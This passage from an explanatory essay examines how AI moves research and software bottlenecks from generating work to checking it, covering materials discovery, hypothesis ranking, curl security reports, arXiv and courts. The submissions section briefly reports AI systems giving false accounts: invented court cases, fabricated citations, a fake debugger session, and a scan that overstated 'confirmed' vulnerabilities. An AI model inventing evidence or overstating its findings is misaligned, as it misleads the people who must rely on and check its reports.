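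The proofs in this project apply to the Lean copies. Only tests check that the copies match the real program, so a rare difference could go unnoticed. And when a proof reveals strange behaviour, Python's developers still have to decide whether it is a bug, since no document specifies the correct behaviour. That decision is easy for a crash but takes judgement for an odd, harmless result that other programs may already depend on.

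Code also has to suit the people who will maintain it. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to merge. It lacked documentation or tests of its own, or ignored the project's style, and METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix each passing attempt. Newer models do much better on tests, and other programs can correct style automatically, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the maintainers want the feature and whether the change will make later work harder, because tests cannot show either.

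Review can therefore become the slow step when AI writes more code. For *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams, compared teams using records from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but their review times were 91% longer. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference, and reviews may have taken longer because changes waited in a queue, not because reviewers read them more carefully. The longer review times did not cancel the gain in merged changes.

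### The work that remains

Even when a machine can determine whether a statement is correct, people still have to choose the statement and interpret the result. Gangloff (2026) emphasises the choice in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. He suggests that mathematicians prized proof because it was the only practical way to check intuitions on a large scale. When there are other ways to check, the scarce skill is knowing whose intuition to trust and which ideas are worth formalising.

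Writing a faithful statement takes skill, but much of that work is reusable. Experts vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before Alpöge's proof existed, and nobody will have to vet it again for the next result that depends on the hypothesis. Less can be reused for new software because each program has its own purpose, so the statement is likely to remain the scarcest part of that work.

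In mathematics, understanding looks scarcer. Every new proof needs its own explanation, and each mathematician who wants to build on its ideas has to learn them. Volunteers certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in a day, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres records, expects that extracting its ideas will take years. AI may shorten that time, but it is also producing more proofs that need explaining. Mathematicians still gain most of their jobs and prizes by proving things first, and Tao wants to move some of that credit to the people who explain and referee. Until universities and journals do so, explaining and refereeing will remain among the least rewarded work in mathematics.

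## Choosing and testing hypotheses in the experimental sciences

Experiments are the final check on the candidates that a generator proposes, but they take time, materials and money, so scientists can test only a small share. The proof checker Lean can reject a thousand bad proofs overnight, whereas a chemist who wants to know whether a predicted crystal can exist must buy the ingredients, heat them for hours and measure the resulting powder. Even then, the measurement may not settle the question.

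### From 2.2 million crystals to 36 powders

In 2023, Google DeepMind released the results of GNoME, a system that proposes inorganic crystals and predicts which are stable. A crystal counts as stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by forming other compounds. Physicists can estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method from quantum mechanics, but the calculations are slow. GNoME learned to predict the results of these calculations, so it could scan millions of candidates.

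*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the paper that introduced GNoME, reports that researchers previously knew of 48,000 crystals calculated to be stable. GNoME added 2.2 million candidates and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, estimates in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (2026) that this release delivered 800 years' worth of scientific progress in a day. He adds that somebody must still make and test the most promising candidates.

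Few of those tests appear in the published record. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's structures with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of known crystals, and found 17 that chemists had recently made. The true number may be higher, because the comparison misses any compound that has been made but not yet catalogued.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri raised a different objection. According to *Computational references are not experiments* (2026), they reviewed some of the GNoME compounds and found almost none that were credible, new and useful at once. A low calculated energy makes a compound more credible, but it is little evidence of whether the compound is new and no evidence of whether it is useful.

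Whether the crystals are new depends on whether they are judged by their combinations of elements or by their ratios of atoms. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 of GNoME's public crystals with 81,531 formulas catalogued since 1980. Only 3.6% used a set of elements found in any of those formulas, but 76.8% had a familiar ratio of atoms. The sample may not be typical of GNoME's crystals as a whole, because DeepMind selected the public ones by a rule it has not fully described.

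Some of these combinations may not exist as separate compounds. The calculation gives every atom a fixed place, but in a furnace, similar metals often share places at random. A crystal that looks new on the computer can therefore turn out to be a known, disordered material when it is made. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) traces GNoME's surplus of low-symmetry crystals to the artificial ordering that the calculation imposes. Many of GNoME's crystals contain metals that could mix in this way. Among the four-element crystals that *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* rated as possible to make, 81% contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made.

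The same problem came up in the dispute over the A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes a system that picks target compounds using databases of calculated energies and chooses recipes with a model trained on published syntheses. Robots then prepare and heat the powders. A program identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, comparing the pattern of X-rays scattered by the powder with the pattern expected for the target. If the synthesis fails, the system adjusts the recipe and tries again.

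Leeman and co-authors argued that the A-Lab's automatic reading of X-ray patterns was unreliable and ignored disorder, and they concluded that none of the claimed new materials was convincingly demonstrated. Swapping similar atoms can leave a diffraction pattern almost unchanged, so a good match does not prove that the atoms sit where the calculation put them. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* searched the crystal database for all the A-Lab's reported products in a few seconds and found two already there with the same composition. Another was very close to a known yttrium gallium oxide, with indium in place of some of the gallium.

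In January 2026, the A-Lab team published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that they had reread the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes. The other four were inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The counts now stand as follows:

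| Stage | Crystals |
|---|---|
| Stable by calculation before GNoME | 48,000 |
| Proposed by GNoME | 2.2 million |
| Rated stable by GNoME | about 380,000 |
| Attempted by the A-Lab, after the correction | 57 |
| Made, by the A-Lab's automatic analysis | 40 |
| Made, by the team's manual analysis | 36 |

The A-Lab's record now supports a narrower claim, that a robot laboratory can plan and carry out syntheses and reach 63% of its targets. The A-Lab spent 17 days on its 57 targets, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field. At that pace, one such lab would need about 310 years to try making each of GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals once.

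Newer generators also have difficulty getting from calculation to laboratory. In *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the company Discovered Materials, AI models propose new electrical insulators that conduct heat well enough for stacked computer chips. By calculation, the seven models averaged between 1.3 and 4 such materials per run, but only one material from any of them had a plausible route to synthesis.

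### Ranking hypotheses before testing them

Medical hypotheses usually have no equivalent of a calculated energy, so language models rank them by argument. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system, runs many copies of a model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then revise the best ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes two cases in which the ranking could be compared with laboratory results.

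José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. Their unpublished answer was that some of the bugs acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked the team's answer first. Because the team had already done the experiments, they could check the ranking against a known result. The match is strong evidence that the system can reach a good hypothesis, but the team's earlier papers may have contained clues, and a single case cannot show how often the top-ranked idea is right.

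Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. This is a laboratory success but weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz. If exactly two of the five drugs work, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time.

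Blekhman reports in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin, a similar system built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, found a possible treatment for the dry form of age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. According to a reader's comment under the post, Robin had proposed an experiment with cells taken directly from the retina and material from light-sensing cells, but the laboratory used a standard cell line and beads because they were faster and easier to get. The result therefore came from a substitute for the experiment Robin had designed, and only clinical trials could show whether the drug helps patients.

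The same reader points out that Robin's developers judged its ranking by how well it agreed with experts and with itself. Neither comparison shows whether highly ranked drugs work more often than low-ranked ones. This gap matters more as systems propose more candidates than laboratories can test, because the ranking determines which drugs are never tested.

### What scientists say about their backlogs

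*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI output.

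These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and the researchers did not count anyone's hypotheses. They recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Backlogs may also have grown for other reasons, such as cuts in laboratory funding.

A larger backlog isn't necessarily a problem either. If a team used to think of twenty ideas a year and test ten, and AI now suggests a hundred, its backlog grows nine times as fast, but its research doesn't slow down. The team may even do better if it tests the best ten of the hundred. A backlog does harm when good ideas wait behind bad ones, and the survey can't show how often that happens.

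Usage records avoid some of the problems of self-report. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. But the records don't cover checking done outside the chat, such as experiments.

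Time saved on ideas may not go into testing them more carefully. In Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, a mathematical model describes a scientist who spends time s finding out a project's value v, then either drops the project or spends time t developing it. Development yields a share u(t) of the full value, with diminishing returns. The scientist does best by continuing until

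v × u′(t) = λ,

where u′(t) is the extra share gained per unit of time and λ is the average value the scientist could earn per unit of time across all projects. If AI shortens s, λ rises. The scientist then develops fewer of the projects, and develops each one less thoroughly.

When AI makes promising projects faster to find, scientists can gain more by developing each one less thoroughly. Suppose a project is worth 10 points after eight weeks of follow-up work or 8 points after four. If finding a project takes sixteen weeks, the thorough version earns 0.42 points a week and the quick version 0.40. If AI cuts the search to four weeks, the thorough version earns 0.83 and the quick version 1.00. Speeding up the follow-up work instead favours thoroughness, because checking a result thoroughly then takes less time away from other projects. Duede and colleagues assume that scientists maximise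 value per unit of time and that institutions stay the same, so their model predicts a pressure on scientists but not how far they will give in to it.

### Making experiments faster

Ran Blekhman explains the limits of faster thinking with Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering. If a stage takes a fraction f of a project and becomes k times as fast, the project takes

(1 − f) + f/k

of its original time. If reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, making them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%. The slow parts are elsewhere. Mice take months to breed, ethics committees take months to approve studies, and grants take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

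However, the law assumes that the other stages don't change, and a better hypothesis can shorten them. A team that needs twenty month-long experiments to find an answer could finish in half the time if it chose them well enough to need only ten. Most of the possible gain from AI in a laboratory therefore comes from choosing experiments better rather than choosing them faster.

In its July 2026 essay, Google DeepMind focuses on increasing the supply of experiments. It urges governments to invest in public laboratories and rent out bench space or instrument time to researchers who want to test computational predictions. It also proposes partnerships between laboratories and AI companies. DeepMind has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays some independent scientists to test hypotheses that AI helped produce.

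The essay's other main proposal is more public money for automated laboratories, including central facilities that outside scientists can book. The US National Science Foundation has already put $100 million towards a national network. DeepMind has an interest in this proposal, since more laboratory capacity would make its systems more useful. But the case for shared facilities doesn't depend on AI, because many scientists already struggle to get time on equipment.

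Automation suits some fields much better than others. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that today's automated laboratories mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that animal studies are much harder. DeepMind acknowledges that robots can't make cells grow faster. New equipment wouldn't shorten the wait for approvals either. Blekhman cites Capable as a company that tackled the whole process. The startup says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To do that, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

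### Letting a model choose the experiment

If experiments are scarce, people may still hope to keep the job of choosing them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this job in AI research. In eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data or training a language model, a human or a model designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total.

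Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed about 43% as much to reach the same score. The interval is wide, so the evidence that Opus 5.5 was more efficient is stronger than the evidence for how much more. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the results don't show whether an expert working with a model would beat either one alone.

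For this kind of work, then, models can now choose experiments well too. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the strongest experts kept one advantage. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 model submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

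Hypotheses are harder to test in a wet laboratory, where people work with chemicals and living cells. In TasteVal, scoring a result usually took under ten minutes, with little random error and a clear measure of success. A biologist may wait months for one noisy result and then disagree with colleagues about what it measured. Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested this difference by hiding the scoring rule on four tasks. The efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four tasks were too few to rule out chance. Repeating runs, as the experts tended to do, would also be more useful with noisier measurements.

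TasteVal gave participants their problems, so it did not test whether models can tell which problems are worth solving. A benchmark from Anthropic tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. Experienced researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time and models about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the answers are themselves researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether those preferences were right.

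Some early evidence from physical laboratories comes from Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University, which grows semiconductors a few atoms thick and works with Google's Co-Scientist team. Published growth settings often fail in another laboratory because they depend on the original equipment. Wang's group gave a model the literature and the details of its own furnace, and the recommended settings worked the first time, where students had expected months of trial and error. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese newspaper profile, bases this on Wang's own account. A fair test would give experts and models the same furnace, target and number of attempts.

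### Deciding what to test next

A laboratory should rank candidates by expected value per unit of whatever is scarcest, which is often equipment time. Suppose compound A has a 60% chance of success, would be worth $200,000 if it succeeded, and needs ten days in the only furnace. Compound B has a 30% chance, would be worth $100,000, and needs one day. B ranks higher because it returns $30,000 per furnace day on average, compared with $12,000 for A, even though A is more likely to succeed and would be worth more. The value should also include what the laboratory would learn from a failure. For example, if fifty drug candidates depend on the same biological mechanism, one experiment on the mechanism could rule out all fifty.

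When candidates are tested in stages, most never reach the most expensive equipment. In the work on plausibility laws for crystals, AI agents generated and tried to refute two million candidate rules and kept eight. In a search for crystals that resist compression, a quick screen based on these rules removed up to 67.3% of the candidates before density functional theory (DFT) calculations, while keeping 99.2% of those that would have passed the DFT stage.

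Cost per candidate rejected is a better guide to the order of tests than the cost of each test, although running cheaper tests first usually makes sense. Suppose a $200 toxicity test rejects 10% of drug candidates and a $500 potency test rejects 80%, independently of each other. The toxicity test costs $2,000 per rejection and the potency test $625. The same candidates pass both tests in either order, but screening 100 candidates costs $65,000 with the toxicity test first and $54,000 with the potency test first.

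Early stages also need an occasional check against the last stage. *Computational references are not experiments* warns that models of battery materials are often trained on calculated voltages and then tested against more calculated voltages. Such a model can do well on every test while repeating the calculations' errors, which only measurements on real batteries would reveal.

A team can test its ranking on cases whose answers it already knows, as Penadés did with Co-Scientist. For example, it can hold out some compounds that chemists recently made and some that they tried and failed to make, then check where they rank. These compounds must not be in the training data, but it is easy to include one by mistake, as the A-Lab team found with the compound it had to remove.

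Known cases may be easier than new ones, so the reader who commented on Robin also suggests testing two or three lower-ranked candidates in every screen. If they succeed as often as the top-ranked ones, the ranking does not help to pick candidates. This comparison takes many screens, because even if twenty low-ranked candidates all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

Records of failed experiments are useful to others only if they include enough detail to explain the failure. A synthesis can fail because the compound cannot exist, the recipe was wrong or the furnace ran too hot, and a model trained only on the fact that it failed can't distinguish these causes. A useful record gives the recipe, the equipment and the raw measurements, and marks unclear results as inconclusive. Szymanski and colleagues could recheck 40 disputed successes more than two years after the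 original paper because they still had the diffraction patterns.

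## Handling floods of submissions to journals, security teams and courts

A laboratory can leave most of its candidates untested when testing gets too expensive. Journals, software projects and courts have less choice about what to check, because their submissions come from strangers. A sender can produce a machine-written paper, security report or legal brief with almost no effort, but the recipient has to work to check each one.

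### When polish stops signalling effort

The effort of writing used to give receivers some protection. Economists call this costly signalling. An act is evidence of a sender's quality if it is easier for good senders than for bad ones. Suppose a publication is worth 100 hours of work to its author, and a convincing manuscript takes a competent researcher 60 hours and someone who doesn't understand the field 300. Only the competent researcher will write one, so a convincing manuscript is some evidence of competence. If a language model can write one for either person in two hours, both will submit, and the editor can no longer use a convincing manuscript to tell them apart.

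The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. He told Singh (2025) that its moderators used to be able to judge many submissions with a quick scan, which showed whether the author knew the field. Now a flawed paper's abstract and even its individual paragraphs can look reasonable, so a moderator has to follow the argument to find the flaw. Ginsparg's son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a complete paper with figures and references, along with instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

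Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, models when receivers give up on checking. Inspection is worthwhile only if

g × Δq ≥ c,

where g is how reliably inspection separates good work from bad (from zero to one), Δq is the difference in value between them, and c is the cost of inspecting one item. If an inspection is 80% reliable and the difference is worth $200, it pays to spend up to $160. Below that threshold, every sender gets the same average reward. Suppose good work is worth 100, bad work is worth 20, and half of all work is good. The average reward is then 60, and a careful author whose work costs 70 to produce gives up. That lowers the average, which drives out more careful authors.

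Cao defines good work as work that reflects long human learning, and assumes that it is worth more than what AI produces. But a security team only needs to know whether a reported flaw is real, no matter how it was found. Cao's example is the software project curl, where poor AI reports put pressure on checking in 2025. The pressure grew in 2026, when most of the AI reports were good.

### curl's reports, from bad to good

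curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its small security team used to pay for reports of real flaws, from $500 for a low-severity one to $10,000 for a critical one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the results in a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*. About one report in six used to be real, but the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 described an attack on curl's HTTP/3 code and included output from a debugger. The function it named did not exist, and the debugger session was fake.

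Recognisable AI reports explain only part of that fall. Cao estimates that they made up about 20% of submissions in 2025. If all of them had been worthless and the rest as good as before, the team would still have confirmed about 13% of reports. Either people also began writing worse reports themselves, or many AI reports went unrecognised.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. In April, Stenberg wrote that since March the team had been confirming 15% to 16% of reports, at about twice the volume of 2025. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, a weekly email, gave the rate as one report every 20 hours, or about eight a week. By late May he was comparing the volume with 2024 as well and found it four to five times as high. Rough weekly figures follow from these ratios:

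| Period | Reports a week | Reports read per real flaw | Real flaws a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 2025 | 4 | 20 to 30 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 6 to 7 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

For each real flaw it found, the team now had to read only about a quarter as many reports as in 2025. But it was finding at least six times as many flaws, and a real flaw takes far more work than a false report. Someone has to write a fix, work out which version introduced the problem, write a public advisory and agree the details with the person who reported it. If judging a report takes two hours and dealing with a real flaw takes twelve more, the team would have spent about ten hours a week on reports in 2025, mostly on judging them, and about 31 in spring 2026, half of them on dealing with real flaws.

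That estimate leaves out ordinary bugs, which don't endanger users but still need fixing. They made up about 43% of reports earlier in 2026, or three to four a week. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, wrote that very few people who send reports contribute a fix. He already worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and in May he wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern for the first time. In April he had expected close to 50 published vulnerabilities for the year. By November the team had confirmed 81, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

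### When repair takes longer than checking

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a curl flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg writes that the team confirmed it within hours. The team released the fix four weeks later, on 14 October. It had cut two weeks from its release schedule but didn't go faster because it did not want to introduce new problems by rushing. Users then have to install the new version, and many don't. Stenberg found that people were still downloading a 2016 curl package with 64 known vulnerabilities almost 1,000 times a week.

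In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 vulnerability reports in a single email, each with a reproducer, a script or program that triggers the problem. Of these, 41 identified problems that needed work. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, a lower share than in the spring, and the other 36 were ordinary bugs. Eleven of these bugs still had no fix when Stenberg wrote about the batch. Many reports included a proposed fix, but a person usually had to write a better one. One report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

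Bugs that seem harmless can become dangerous later, as happened with PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks, known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, confirms that a small group of maintainers already knew of the problem.

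*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. People had found bugs two years earlier, so AI's more important contribution was to show that they mattered. A verdict of "not exploitable" is partly a judgement about how much effort an attack would take. AI reduces that effort, so old verdicts need rechecking as models improve. Curl faces the same risk, because it has raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability and now treats more reports as ordinary bugs.

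PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days earlier. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts before the fixes came out. People who ran websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it was in place, rather than checking whether the flaws were real.

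Whittaker concludes that website owners largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The outcome doesn't settle the question, because the fixes may have arrived in time or the attacks may have been harder to carry out than people feared.

The PHP Foundation had begun paying for more repair work before the emergency. Its *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (September 2026) announced that it was using grant money to have a developer work on outstanding issues that do not count as vulnerabilities. Fixing them also heads off future reports. Faster work at one stage had lengthened the queue at the next, as with the later stages in Tao's account of mathematics.

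### More papers and less informative prose

The best evidence on journals comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They analysed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 and used the words in each abstract to estimate whether a language model had helped write it. They compared authors who started using models with similar authors who didn't. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If half the authors in a field raise their output by 50%, the field's referees receive 25% more manuscripts.

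Kusumegi and colleagues also measured the complexity of each preprint's writing, based on sentence and word length, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. An editor who doesn't know whether an author used AI can no longer tell if complex prose is a good or bad sign.

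The study does not prove that the models caused either change. Researchers with several papers nearly finished may have been the most likely to start using AI, and detecting AI use from abstracts misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of merit, since some good papers take longer to publish. The data cover only early models, so the effect today could be larger, smaller or reversed.

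Output rose most for researchers who probably found English hardest. It rose by 43% to 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 24% to 46% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Some of the extra papers are therefore sound work that used to be slow to write up, but others add little. Cao cites research on papers that test a single association in NHANES, an American health database. Their publication rate was steady for nearly a decade, then rose about 47-fold around the time language models became widely available. A follow-up found hundreds that analysed the same pair of variables as another paper, and although each may be correct, a referee still has to read it.

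Referees also miss errors that are easy to check. Cao cites a field report on submissions to ICLR 2026 that found fabricated citations in at least 50 of 300 papers examined. Each paper had already gone through three to five expert reviews. A fabricated citation shows that the authors did not check their references, which is a reason to doubt the rest of their checking, though it doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong.

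arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025. On 31 October, it said that it would probably reject review articles and position papers in computer science unless the authors could show that the work had passed peer review. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, according to 404 Media. The rule saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on checks that journals and conferences have already done. It also means that authors of good review articles must wait for peer review, the delay that arXiv exists to avoid.

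In 2026 arXiv also set a penalty for unchecked AI output. Authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unmistakable signs of it, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that some authors must then have their work peer-reviewed elsewhere before posting it, typically for three papers. All co-authors share responsibility, except people whose names were added without their knowledge. The rule catches careless authors, but someone who deletes the false references from a paper with an empty argument can still get through.

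### Invented cases in court

Courts have less freedom than arXiv to turn submissions away, since a judge has to respond to a brief even if a chatbot wrote it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The fine went to the court rather than to the airline, whose lawyers had to search for those decisions before telling the judge they couldn't find them.

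Cao argues that sanctions have worked in law because skipping the check now leaves a lawyer worse off than doing it. Sanctions may well have made many lawyers more careful, but they have not stopped invented material from reaching the courts. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed more than 500 such cases by the end of 2025. That total can't show whether lawyers check more often than before, because it includes only the cases somebody caught and doesn't measure how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI.

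A citation to an invented case is one of the easier errors to find, because anyone with a legal database can search for the case's name. Finding out that a real case doesn't support the argument takes longer, because somebody has to read it. The opposing side usually does that work first, and its client pays for it. People who represent themselves have no law licence, so the threat of losing one can't motivate them to check their citations.

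### Comparing the remedies

Every way of reducing the flood also keeps out some good submissions:

| Remedy | Works best when | Tends to shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Removing rewards | Senders mainly want money | Researchers who live on rewards |
| Fees or deposits | Good senders can predict success | Volunteers and people with little money |
| Identity and reputation | Good senders are already known | Newcomers and outsiders |
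| Disclosure of AI use | Senders risk something by lying | Honest users of AI |
| Penalties | Senders have something to lose | People who make one careless mistake |
| Submission limits | Little is urgent | Everyone, including urgent cases |
| Machine-checkable evidence | A program can test the claim | People whose claims no program can test |
| Automatic triage | Somebody audits its mistakes | Good but unusual submissions |

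curl's experience is weak evidence for removing rewards. A few days after the payments ended, Stenberg saw little difference, and someone at his talk reported a 600% increase at a project that had never paid for reports. Quality did recover in March, but more than twenty other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same flood of good reports. Better AI tools explain that shared improvement more easily than one project's decision to stop paying.

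A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per security report and paying back $20 if the flaw was real. A sender would break even only if half of their reports were real. At curl's rate of about 15%, the average sender would lose $7 a report, so the fee would drive away many useful people. If the refund also covered ordinary bugs, about 58% of reports would qualify and the average sender would gain $1.60. A small fee would also fail to deter weak reports when rewards are large, since a 4% chance of curl's old $500 payment was worth $20.

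Journals could charge in work instead of money. In Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, researchers earn credits by writing good reviews and spend them on submissions. The price changes each month according to

new price = old price + γ × (submissions − review capacity),

where γ sets how fast it moves. Newcomers start with some credits, and people returning from career breaks can get waivers. Farooq and Iqbal have not yet tried this on a real conference. Groups of friends could inflate one another's ratings, which they hope to prevent with random audits and by looking for suspicious patterns.

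Identity checks suit arXiv better than curl. Ginsparg says that arXiv's surge comes mainly from new submitters, and one idea is to require a colleague's endorsement for every first paper. Submitters can currently avoid this step by using an institutional email address, which is easy to get and which a chatbot recommended to Ginsparg's son. At curl, most reports come from people the team doesn't know, so a reputation rule would keep out many of those who find real flaws. Bans did little there either, because a banned sender could open a new account the next day. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can't judge papers by their prose may rely more on famous names and institutions. Researchers who struggle with English would then lose much of what they have gained from AI.

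curl also tried asking senders whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped doing so. The answer would be useless now, because every recent report involved AI to some extent. Some judges require lawyers to certify their use of AI, which is likelier to work because a lawyer who lies to a court risks far more than an anonymous sender does. The same difference makes penalties more effective against lawyers than against people who report bugs under a pseudonym.

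curl accepted no security reports throughout July 2026. The maintainers recovered and caught up on neglected work, and no emergency came up. They were partly lucky, because if the serious flaw reported in September had been reported in early July, the team would not have read about it until August. Stenberg doesn't know whether attackers gained anything from the pause. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* took less risk when a flood of machine-written stories led it to close to submissions for about three weeks in early 2023, since a delay in reading short stories harms nobody.

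Reproducers are the most promising requirement for software reports. They used to be hard to write, but a sender can now get one from a model with a prompt or two, so requiring them excludes few honest people. The security team has to run the reproducer, however, because a fake debugger session can look convincing. Even a working reproducer proves only that something happens, not that it endangers anyone. In Anthropic's batch, for example, 40 reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Journals and courts could similarly use a program to check that every cited work exists, which would catch invented references but not real ones that fail to support the claim.

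Automatic triage is less reliable where applying the standard takes judgement. In May 2026, a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent hours on them and agreed with one. At arXiv, each new filter is useful only for a short time because models and users change so quickly. The PHP Foundation has people do the first sorting. According to its *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the foundation's team checks reports and usually adds a reproducer before passing them on, but leaves the verdict to each project. Farooq and Iqbal propose that people recheck a random 10% of a model's verdicts on peer reviews.

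None of these remedies fixes a vulnerability, so curl is also trying to share the work among more people. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past submissions fell below high severity. Attackers can read the reports too, and they now have longer to use a vulnerability before the fix ships. Stenberg would rather have companies that depend on curl pay for more developers. During the July pause, only customers with support contracts could get help with security problems, but no new company signed up.

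## Curating music, books and images

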